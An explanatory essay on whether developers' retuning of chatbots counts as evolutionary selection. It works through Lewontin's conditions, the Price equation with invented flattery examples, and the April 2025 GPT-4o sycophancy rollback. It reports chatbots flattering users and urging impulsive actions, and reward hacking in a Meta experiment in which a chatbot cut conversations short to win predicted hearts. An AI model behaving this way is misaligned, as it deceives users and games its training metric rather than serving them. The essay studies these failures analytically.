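# Whether developers' tuning of chatbots counts as evolutionary selection

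## How chatbots change, and what selection means in evolutionary theory

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. The population of chatbots changes in two ways. Some models gain users and have successors, while others lose users and go out of service. Developers also rework the models they keep, often in response to what users rate highly or come back for. Biologists speak of selection when a population changes because some of its members survive or reproduce better than others. Researchers disagree about whether the deliberate reworking of chatbots also counts as selection.

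Suppose that only two chatbots exist, A and B, and each has half of all users. When users share their work, A gives unearned praise 60 per cent of the time and B does so 20 per cent of the time. Flattery here is a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency in how a model behaves. The average rate across all users is 40 per cent. It can rise to 50 per cent if some users switch from B to A, or if B's developer retrains B to flatter more.

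| | At the start | Users leave B for A | B's developer retrains B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of users | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| How often A flatters | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| How often B flatters | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Average over all users | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Differential survival here means that some models keep or gain users, copies and successors while others lose them, because of their traits. Retuning means that a developer deliberately changes a model's dispositions. A trait can become more common in conversations because users switch between two unchanged models, or because a developer retunes the model they already use. Samples of conversations taken before and after could show the same rise in both cases.

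The average in the table is a weighted sum, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, build a mathematical theory of evolving populations on the same sum:

average = q × f₁ + (1 − q) × f₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the behaviours of two lines of descent (for each, the probability of choosing one of two possible actions), and q is the first line's share of the population. In what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, f₁ and f₂ stay fixed and only q changes. In Lamarckian evolution, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they have learned, so f₁ and f₂ change too. With fixed behaviours, a population depends on the variants it starts with, and Lo and Zhao prove that adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited variant is rare at first. Inherited learning removes that dependence. The theorem concerns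 abstract individuals rather than real products, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. If hardly any chatbot flatters, users switching chatbots can make flattery common only slowly, while a developer can train it in with one release.

### How a version is made, and what makes a lineage

Work on a new model starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict each fragment of text in a vast collection from the fragments before it. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at conversation.

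Post-training turns the network into a chatbot. Developers train it further on example conversations, then have people or other models score its answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of what users experience as a chatbot's character comes from this stage, including traits that nobody asked for. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that human raters can reward only what they believe to be right, so a model that repeats their mistakes scores well. This kind of training can therefore unintentionally produce a chatbot that flatters its users.

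The developer next writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt takes minutes and alters the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Before release, the developer usually compares several trained versions, called candidates, and picks one. The weights then stay the same until the next update, even as the model talks with users. Anything the model "learns" in those conversations reaches a later version only if it enters the data for another round of training. Updates can happen quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

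A lineage is a series of model versions, each made from or modelled on the one before. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, lists several ways in which one version can give rise to another. A developer may continue training from saved weights, fine-tune them on a narrower set of examples, or train a new network to imitate the old one's answers (distillation). It may also train a new model from scratch with a changed design, changed data or a changed objective. In this last case the new model inherits no weights, and is linked to the old one only through what it keeps of the design, data and objective. A brand name is a poor guide to descent, since a company can put an unrelated model behind a familiar product. Lineages also mix, because AI developers freely share and borrow improvements, as Boudry and Friederich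 observe in *The Selfish Machine*.

Dalla Riva also distinguishes two levels of change. Within a single training run, millions of small adjustments improve one network, and Dalla Riva classes this as development, comparable to the growth of an organism rather than the evolution of a species. The things that could evolve are whole trained models and their lineages. Post-training is hard to assign to either level. Dalla Riva's table of equivalents lists fine-tuning under reproduction and training on human feedback under mutation, so a single round of retuning may both create the offspring and determine how it differs from its parent. Dalla Riva adds that such mutations are directed, because engineers look at failures and design improvements, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism.

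### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for evolution by natural selection comes from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, the individuals in a population vary in form, physiology and behaviour. Second, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments, which is called differential fitness. Third, fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that the population will change as long as all three principles hold.

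Lewontin deliberately kept the conditions general. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The conditions can apply to molecules as well as organisms. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which bare RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a certain inhibitor, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both took 1.0 minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the inhibitor was present. Lewontin concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve", which is general enough that we can ask whether the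 conditions apply to chatbots.

Variation is the easiest condition to find in chatbots. Given the same weak business plan, one chatbot may call it brilliant while another lists its flaws. It is less clear which chatbots belong to the same population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry describes the criticism that Lewontin's conditions do not specify the population in which selection is supposed to happen. For example, a companion app and a programming assistant may differ greatly in how much they flatter users without ever competing for the same person.

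A possible case of inheritance is a chatbot whose new version praises bad plans much as the old one did because the developer reused the old ratings in training. Lewontin's wording requires only a correlation, and a 1978 version of the conditions requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. Hendrycks calls the condition retention and argues that it doesn't require copying, because even a model trained from scratch uses designs, data and training environments that worked before. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith sets a stricter standard, which Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, treats as representative of the usual view. Under this standard, offspring must resemble their parents because of the parents' role in producing them. Distillation easily meets it, since the old model's answers shape the new one.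 But two successive versions might both flatter users only because the same staff wrote the same guidelines for each. That resemblance would not meet the standard, because it would come from the company rather than the earlier model.

Differential fitness would hold if users returned more often to a chatbot that praised them than to one that didn't, and its developer then kept it running and built the next version on it. Hendrycks expects such traits to matter because a product can spread by being useful or by only seeming useful. But growth alone does not show that a chatbot's disposition caused it, because a chatbot installed on every new phone may gain millions of users whether or not it praises them.

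All three conditions can be present without producing change, because the parents with many offspring need not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. The encyclopedia entry credits this point to the philosopher Samir Okasha. For example, developers might retrain the popular flattering chatbots to be blunt, while obscure ones pass their flattery on to successors that hardly anyone uses. Flattery would then help a chatbot grow, and successors would generally resemble their predecessors, but flattery need not spread.

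Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a setting in which the three conditions plainly hold. Twenty language-model agents, differing only in their system prompts, solved arithmetic problems for payment. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that paid for accuracy, the population came to answer 94 per cent of problems correctly. In a market that charged for each token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), the population became terse and accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. A control run without selection separated these effects from any bias in how the prompts were altered. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had a memory, so the population adapted, rather than any single agent.

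Commercial chatbots differ from those agents because a company would notice and retrain a product whose accuracy dropped to 10 per cent. Dalla Riva states conditions under which the mathematics of selection would apply to lineages of models, and considers those conditions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in the commercial market.

### What survival and reproduction could mean for a model

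An animal's death and its offspring are usually easy to identify, but a chatbot's evolutionary success could be defined in at least four ways, which can give conflicting results.

In the simplest sense, a chatbot survives as long as people can use it. Some philosophers of biology accept this kind of persistence as a form of fitness even where nothing reproduces. Papale discusses their favourite example, the quaking aspen, which can send up new trunks from a shared root system and so form a single organism that covers over 100 acres and lives for thousands of years. Papale objects that persistence alone only thins out a population. It can explain why certain traits remain, but it has difficulty explaining how new ones arise, because the population will probably die out before useful changes accumulate. Similarly, the retirement of some chatbots might explain why the remaining ones flatter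 users, but it would not explain how any chatbot came to do so.

User share measures success by growth, as with the spreading aspen, and corresponds to q in Lo and Zhao's sum. It also approximates the number of copies, since a company with more users runs its model on more machines at once. Copies also multiply when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The copies are exact, so they add no variation until someone modifies them.

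Successors look most like offspring, and Dalla Riva's account treats them as central. In that account, a lineage does well if developers copy it, keep it, distil it or use it as the base for further training. A model can therefore succeed by being replaced, since the lineage keeps its users when a company retires a popular version and moves everyone to the new one. But counting successors can miss large differences in popularity, because most companies replace one flagship with one other. Two lineages may each produce one successor a year even if one has a hundred times as many users.

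The four measures also differ in who decides the outcome. Users together determine user share by choosing among the models they are offered. The developer decides whether a model stays in service and whether it gets a successor, and also does the retuning. If the measure is successors, then the developer decides both which models reproduce and how they change, and sometimes makes the two decisions together.

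### What depends on the answer

People have begun to base forecasts of future AI behaviour on claims about selection. Hendrycks argues that one can predict basic traits of AI systems without knowing how they will work by asking what natural selection would favour, much as people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity. He predicts selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also starts from selection but predicts nearly the reverse, arguing that developers and users select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic and gives it no drive to dominate. Both forecasts assume that selection shapes the models, but they differ on what gets selected.

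If chatbots are shaped mostly by retuning, a forecast needs other premises, about what developers are aiming for and how well they can check the result. Those premises may not be reassuring. Lo and Zhao show that when a system improves itself against a faulty measure of success, a wider search only makes it reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps rising. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

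Others see no such division between design and evolution. According to a warning about "evolvable AI" that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research publicised in 2026, improvement by design is a reason to expect faster evolution, because useful variants would no longer depend on chance mutations. Boudry and Friederich hold that a process becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct its changes. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended the warning in *Reply to Boudry*.

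A more hopeful view also depends on whether tuning counts as selection. On this view, competition will lead advanced agents of different origins to stable, shared values, because any lineage that departs from those values will lose ground to the rest. This requires lineages to lose ground because of their dispositions, and to do so before a developer changes those dispositions for some other reason.

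## Measuring selection and retuning separately

The Price equation divides a change in a population's average into a selection term, which comes from some members growing faster than others, and a transmission term, which comes from successors differing from their predecessors. For chatbots, the selection term covers users moving between lineages, and the transmission term covers changes within lineages, including retuning.

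Price (1970) introduced the equation in *Selection and Covariance*, a short paper about gene frequencies, but included an example that doesn't involve genes. Suppose that students with higher IQs are more likely to finish a course. The students who finish will then have a higher average IQ than the students who started, even if nobody's IQ changes. The selection term measures that difference. If the course also changes people's IQs, the transmission term measures that change.

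### The equation

For a population of chatbot lineages, the equation is:

z̄′ − z̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) × zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ × (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | a label for one lineage |
| Σ | add up the results for all lineages |
| qᵢ and qᵢ′ | lineage i's share of users, before and after |
| zᵢ and zᵢ′ | how often lineage i flatters, before and after |
| z̄ and z̄′ | the average rate of flattery over all users, before and after |

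The selection term, Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) × zᵢ, multiplies each lineage's change in share by its old rate of flattery. It gives the change in the average rate that would have happened if users had moved but every chatbot had kept its old behaviour. The transmission term, Σ qᵢ′ × (zᵢ′ − zᵢ), multiplies each lineage's change in rate by its new share.

In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) derives the equation by adding and subtracting a hypothetical average, Σ qᵢ′ × zᵢ, which combines the new shares with the old behaviours. The selection term is this hypothetical average minus the old average, and the transmission term is the new average minus the hypothetical one. The two terms always add up to the total change. Frank also stresses that qᵢ′ has an unusual definition, the fraction of the later population that descends from lineage i, whatever the descendants are like.

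Biologists more often write the equation with fitness in it:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here w is a lineage's fitness, which for chatbots could be the number of users it has afterwards divided by the number it had before. The average fitness, w̄, is the growth of the whole market, and Δ means "change in". Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and flattery, is positive if the lineages that flatter more also tend to grow more. E(w × Δz) is the average change in behaviour, weighted by each lineage's starting share and growth. Dividing both sides by w̄ gives the same two terms as before. Frank (2011) points out in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that, because of this weighting, a parent that reproduces little also contributes little to the transmission term. Likewise, a drastic retuning of a chatbot that almost everyone has abandoned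 will hardly affect the average.

### An invented example with three lineages

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Lineage 1 | Lineage 2 | Lineage 3 | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users before | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Share of users after | 40% | 30% | 30% | |
| Flattery before | 10% | 20% | 30% | 17% |
| Flattery after | 20% | 25% | 25% | 23% |

The average rises by 6 percentage points. If only the shares had changed, the new average would have been 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 19 per cent, so the selection term is 2 points. The developers changed the three rates by +10, +5 and −5 points. The transmission term is the sum of these changes weighted by the new shares, 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 4 points.

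The fitness version gives the same result. The market as a whole did not grow, so the lineages have fitnesses of 0.8, 1 and 1.5, with an average of 1. Lineage 1 flattered less than average and shrank, while Lineage 3 flattered more than average and grew, so the covariance between fitness and flattery is positive, at 2 points.

The equation can distinguish between changes that look the same from outside, although critics have called it useless because it is true by definition. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who wrote that "nothing is achieved in reality" by using it. The equation can't predict next year's flattery, because users and developers may behave differently by then.

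Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, demonstrated this with simulated populations of 1,000 singers. In each of 20 generations, every new singer learned from five singers in the generation before. Nettle measured the songs' complexity by how unpredictable they were. In the first simulation, simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately on average. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but tended to simplify what they heard. In the third, complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified them so much that songs became simpler anyway. The graphs of average complexity look almost identical, even though selection caused the decline in the first simulation, was absent from the second and worked against the decline in the third.

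Likewise, if developers added flattery fast enough, it could become more common even while users were leaving the chatbots that flatter them. In genetics, a steady trend is better evidence of selection because the transmission term is usually close to zero. DNA copying is accurate, and mutations are undirected. Nettle argues that one can't assume this about culture, since people alter what they learn in consistent directions. The assumption is even less safe for retuned chatbots.

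Nettle also discusses experiments in which each person hears a story and retells it to the next. Every version has exactly one descendant, so selection is impossible, but the stories still change in systematic ways. Similarly, if each company in a market replaced its one chatbot with one successor and kept the same users, the selection term would be zero however much the chatbots changed.

### How the result depends on the unit

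The equation works for any unit that has ancestors and descendants. In *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, for instance, the members of the population can be individuals or groups. The choice of unit can change how much of a trend counts as selection.

Suppose, in a second invented example, that an AI lab has a model that flatters 10 per cent of the time. The lab trains four candidates from it, which flatter 10, 12, 16 and 22 per cent of the time, and releases the last one. If the units are lineages, the whole 12-point rise in flattery belongs to the transmission term. If the units are candidates, directed training added 5 points by raising the average to 15 per cent, and choosing the candidate at 22 per cent added the other 7.

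The split also depends on the candidates the lab threw away. If the lab had trained a single version that flattered 22 per cent of the time, all 12 points would have come from directed training. Users would have received the same product either way, so nobody could tell from the released models alone which had happened.

Frank explains how to combine such levels. When the units are groups, each group's change in behaviour can itself be divided into selection and transmission within the group, and the division can be repeated at lower levels. In the example with three lineages, suppose that Lineage 1's developer trained candidates that flattered 14 per cent of the time on average, then released one that flattered 20 per cent of the time. Of the 4 points that Lineage 1 contributed to the transmission term, 1.6 now come from directed training and 2.4 from the choice of candidate. Adding those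 2.4 points to the 2 that came from users changing chatbots makes selection responsible for 4.4 of the 6 points, instead of 2. The amount attributed to selection therefore depends heavily on whether a lab's choice among candidates counts as "selection", which cannot be decided by arithmetic.

Even with the units fixed, there is more than one way to divide the change. Frank derives an alternative form of the equation:

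Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) / w̄ + E(Δz)

This version uses the new traits in the selection term, and its transmission term gives no extra weight to members that grow. For the three lineages, it attributes 0.5 points to selection and 5.5 to transmission. The selection term is smaller because, by the end, Lineage 3 flatters only 5 points more than Lineage 1, so users moving from one to the other changes the average less.

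The two forms also treat discarded candidates differently. Suppose each of the four candidates counts as a separate line that began at its parent's 10 per cent. The standard form then puts all 12 points into transmission, because the starting points were identical and the discarded candidates have a weight of zero. The alternative form includes the discarded candidates in the average change, so it gives 5 points of transmission and 7 of selection.

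The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the alternative because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Frank thinks each form suits different problems, and gives the example of very sick animals that never breed but would have abnormal offspring if they did. The alternative form counts those abnormalities even though no such offspring exist. Discarded candidates fall awkwardly between real and hypothetical offspring, since they existed but no customer ever used them.

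### How economists divide productivity growth

Economists face a similar problem when an industry becomes more productive. Its factories may have improved, or the better factories may have grown at the expense of the worse ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, compared ways of separating these effects, using records of individual American manufacturing plants. Their preferred method has five parts:

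- the within part is the change in each continuing plant's productivity, weighted by its old share of the industry;
- the between part is the change in each continuing plant's share, weighted by how far its old productivity was above or below the industry average;
- the cross part multiplies each continuing plant's change in productivity by its change in share;
- the entry part is positive if new plants are more productive than the old industry average;
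- the exit part is positive if the plants that closed were less productive than that average.

They also tried a second method, which averages the old and new shares and has no cross part. The table gives their results for 1977 to 1987, as percentages of total productivity growth. For multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and materials together, each plant's share is its share of output. For labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, each plant's share is its share of hours.

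| | Within | Between | Cross | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity, old shares | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Multifactor productivity, average shares | 65 | 10 | none | 25 |
| Labour productivity, old shares | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| Labour productivity, average shares | 70 | 0 | none | 30 |

Entry and exit account for about a quarter to a third of growth under every method. The other results are less stable, and the between part of multifactor productivity changes sign between methods. In the invented example with three lineages, the method with old shares gives 5.5 points within lineages, 2 between them and −1.5 for the cross part. The method with average shares gives 4.75 within and 1.25 between. A researcher who attributed some percentage of the rise in flattery to "selection" would therefore also need to state the formula.

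The cross part matters because changing a product can also change its popularity. In 1980 the average American steelworker worked at a mill with 7,000 workers, and in 1985 at one with 4,000. Foster and colleagues report that the mills became much more productive as they shrank. Retuning a chatbot could similarly win or lose users, and how one counts this depends on how often one measures.

Suppose two chatbots each have half of all users, and both flatter 10 per cent of the time. One developer then retunes its chatbot to flatter 30 per cent of the time, which raises the average to 20 per cent. Over the rest of the year, that chatbot's share of users grows to 75 per cent, which raises the average to 25 per cent. Someone who measured before the retuning, just after it and at the end of the year would find 10 points of transmission followed by 5 of selection. Someone who measured only at the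 start and end of the year would attribute all 15 points to transmission, because the chatbots were identical at the start. Infrequent measurements can therefore hide selection when developers retune quickly.

Longer intervals also mean that more plants appear in only one of the two measurements and can't be compared. Plants that had opened since the previous measurement employed about 1 per cent of workers when the interval was one year and 26 per cent when it was ten. Melitz and Polanec (2012), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, found that errors in how economists count entry and exit could account for up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years.

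Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, describes the method of Foster and colleagues as a slight generalisation of the Price equation. He warns that shifts between plants don't always reflect competition, because managers may decide to move work from one plant to another. Similarly, AI companies can retire one product and transfer its users to another. Holm also found that in Denmark, between 1992 and 2010, the movement of workers from manufacturing to services made selection among firms look weaker than it was. Services have lower labour productivity, so the movement pulled down the average even where better firms were growing within each industry. Averages across chatbots could mislead in the same way. If people spent more time with companion apps and less with programming assistants, average flattery might rise even if the blunter products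 were gaining share in both categories.

### Causes, copying and missing parents

The selection term would still be 2 points if Lineage 3 had gained its users only because its company made it free. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the terms have a causal meaning only with substantive assumptions about what causes what. Frank (2026) similarly calls the division pure algebra in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*. The division takes on a causal meaning when someone specifies a "what if" comparison, such as what would have happened to Lineage 3 if it had flattered less at the same price.

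Regression can help with such comparisons by modelling each lineage's growth as depending on both its flattery and its price, then dividing the selection term between them. But three lineages are far too few for this, and the model can include only causes that someone has thought of and measured. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises Okasha and Otsuka for setting aside hidden common causes. For example, an ambitious company might both advertise heavily and train its chatbot to praise people, and its growth might be due entirely to the advertising. A trial that randomly assigns users to different versions would give better evidence of what flattery does.

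The transmission term does not measure only retuning either. Frank says it contains everything that the selection term leaves out. It would include an unintended effect of training a chatbot to write better code. It could also include a change in the users. If more people start asking a chatbot about their poems, it may flatter more often even though its weights and instructions are the same. Researchers can remove this effect by giving every version the same test questions.

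Lineage 2 might flatter more than before because its developer borrowed a training method from Lineage 3. When the units are lineages of models, this change belongs to the transmission term. If the units were training methods, the borrowing would count as a successful method gaining a descendant. The equation allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each with a fractional share, but someone has to choose the fractions. Nettle cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all.

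New lineages pose the opposite problem, since they may have no clear parent. Frank describes an extension of the equation, by Godfrey-Smith and the biologist Benjamin Kerr, that gives such newcomers a term of their own. In a simplified version, p is the newcomers' share of the later population:

total change = (1 − p) × (selection + transmission) + p × (newcomers' average − old average)

Suppose that a new company joins the three lineages, takes a tenth of each one's users and offers a chatbot that flatters 37 per cent of the time. The total rise is now 7.4 points. If the newcomer has no parent, it contributes 2 points, selection contributes 1.8 and transmission 3.6. If the company trained its chatbot to imitate Lineage 3's answers, however, one could count it as a descendant of Lineage 3. That choice raises selection's contribution by more than two thirds, to 3.1 points, and transmission's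 to 4.3.

### What a real calculation would need

Four things are enough to measure selection with the Price equation, according to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018): an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait value of every member of both, and a record of which ancestor each descendant came from. For chatbots, a calculation would need:

- a list of the models in use at two or more dates, including those that appeared or disappeared in between;
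- each model's share of use at each date;
- each model's rate of flattery, measured with the same questions and under the system prompt that users actually had;
- a record of which models the developers made from which others;
- for a calculation inside a lab, the same measurements for every candidate, including the discarded ones.

"Share of use" could mean the share of people, conversations or words, and these can differ if a few people use a chatbot all day. In the American plant data, improvement within plants explained 45 per cent of the growth in output per hour when Foster and colleagues weighted plants by output, and 77 per cent when they weighted them by hours worked. Usage figures for chatbots are also incomplete, because a company's total number of users doesn't include a breakdown by version, and nobody has a complete count of conversations with models that people run on their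 own computers.

Errors in these figures can create false patterns. Foster and colleagues explain that if a plant overstates its hours, it will seem larger and less productive than it is. Likewise, overcounting a chatbot's conversations and dividing its flattering replies by that number will make the chatbot seem more popular and less flattering than it is.

Researchers have applied the equation to online communities, where many of the same difficulties arise. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses it to compare the strength of selection under different ways of dividing a population of shared artefacts, which people modify one after another. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to the institutions of online communities and treats change outside the selection term as random. It would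 be a mistake to call that change random for chatbots, since developers would have made much of it deliberately.

Simulations, such as the market simulated by Pilgrim and colleagues, avoid most of the gaps in the data because they can record every ancestor and descendant. An AI company could come fairly close to this for its own products if it kept its discarded candidates and tested them all the same way, but it would still have to estimate how many people were using its competitors' models.

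## How developers retune a chatbot in response to user metrics

Developers retune a chatbot in rounds. In each round they decide what behaviour to reward, train new versions, test them, release one and watch how people use it. Training is directed modification, while choosing which version to release is closer to selection, so a single update can combine the two.

### From reward signals to release

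OpenAI described how it trains ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update made the chatbot flatter its users. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of honesty. In reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that makes high-scoring answers more likely, OpenAI combines scores from several reward signals. Separate signals may score whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Developers decide how much each signal counts towards the total, which shapes how the finished chatbot behaves.

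Users' reactions are too rare to use directly as a reward. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, but do so for only about 0.1 per cent of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, therefore trained a second model on a million past replies to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. This kind of model, called a reward model, can score as many new replies as are needed for training.

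Reinforcement learning can involve choosing among variants. Han and colleagues had their chatbot write four answers to each prompt, then updated it using the best-scoring one. But they chose among answers rather than models, and ended up with one altered model.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to the training separately, then combines them into a candidate model. Offline evaluations, which use sets of test questions instead of real users, measure the model's skill at tasks such as mathematics and coding. Expert testers chat with it to judge how it feels to use, which the company calls a "vibe check". If the model looks promising and passes the safety checks, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

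| Step | What the developer does | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | Decides which scores count, and how much | Directed modification |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjusts a model towards high-scoring answers | Directed modification, using a choice among answers |
| Candidates | Combines adjustments into complete versions | Directed modification |
| Offline evaluations | Drops candidates that score badly | Choice among variants |
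| Expert trials | Looks for problems the scores may have missed | Choice among variants |
| A/B test | Compares versions on real users | Choice among variants |
| Release decision | Picks a candidate or keeps the old version | Choice among variants |
| Monitoring | Collects ratings, complaints and usage figures | Neither, but it informs both |
| Emergency change to the system prompt | Tells the released model to behave differently | Directed modification |
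| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into service | Choice among variants |

In an A/B test, the company assigns each user a version of the chatbot, measures how users react and chooses which version to keep. It can also ignore the result. This is the part of retuning that looks most like selection by users, although they don't pick the version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's April update to it combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

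*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose among versions of GPT-4o. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions with slightly different recipes. The company kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of its users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. By then the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

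Some of the expert testers were uneasy about HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good, and the company released HH.

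The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company watched the early signs for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night its staff changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

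OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. The changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose that a model can give an honest or a flattering answer about a weak business plan, and that training scores each answer for its quality and for how much users will like it.

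| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8 | 7 |
| Liking | 4 | 9 |
| Total if liking counts for 10% | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Total if liking counts for 20% | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Training favours the honest answer as long as users' liking for an answer counts for less than a sixth of the total score. If two teams each propose raising that share by 10 percentage points, starting from zero, either change will pass when tested alone, but together they will raise it to 20% and produce a chatbot that flatters users.

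OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, could block future launches even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. These measures mostly affect which candidate model is released. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change the training itself by revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

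### Why a successful trait can disappear within days

HH had won its A/B test and reached every ChatGPT user, but OpenAI withdrew it in less than a week. A gene that has spread through a whole population can't disappear so abruptly, because its frequency falls only as its carriers die or leave fewer offspring. OpenAI could replace HH for everyone because all ChatGPT users reach the model through its servers and it had kept the previous version. It didn't have to wait for users to leave or for a rival to grow. A developer can't do this with copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

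A rollback also brings back everything else about the old version. OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which was also rather sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Some flattery therefore remained because it came with those improvements. This is similar to what biologists call genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it lies close to a useful one on the chromosome.

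Developers can train a new version to remove an unwanted trait while keeping the useful ones, but this takes longer and may introduce new problems. OpenAI first tried changing the system prompt, which was quicker, but later restored the older model anyway.

### How a metric departs from the aim

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of the user ratings. In a more controlled experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot identically except for the weight of predicted hearts in the reward. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. They then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

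| Setting for hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase was from only about 0.1 per cent of replies to 0.128 per cent. Most of the visible change was a more cheerful tone. The result in the "bye" row arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot began to end conversations that the user hadn't finished. The version with the strongest setting sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

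Hearts had seemed a sensible metric. Han and colleagues had found that when hearts' share of a new user's feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. But satisfaction may lead people both to give hearts and to stay. If so, a chatbot could get more hearts without making anyone more satisfied.

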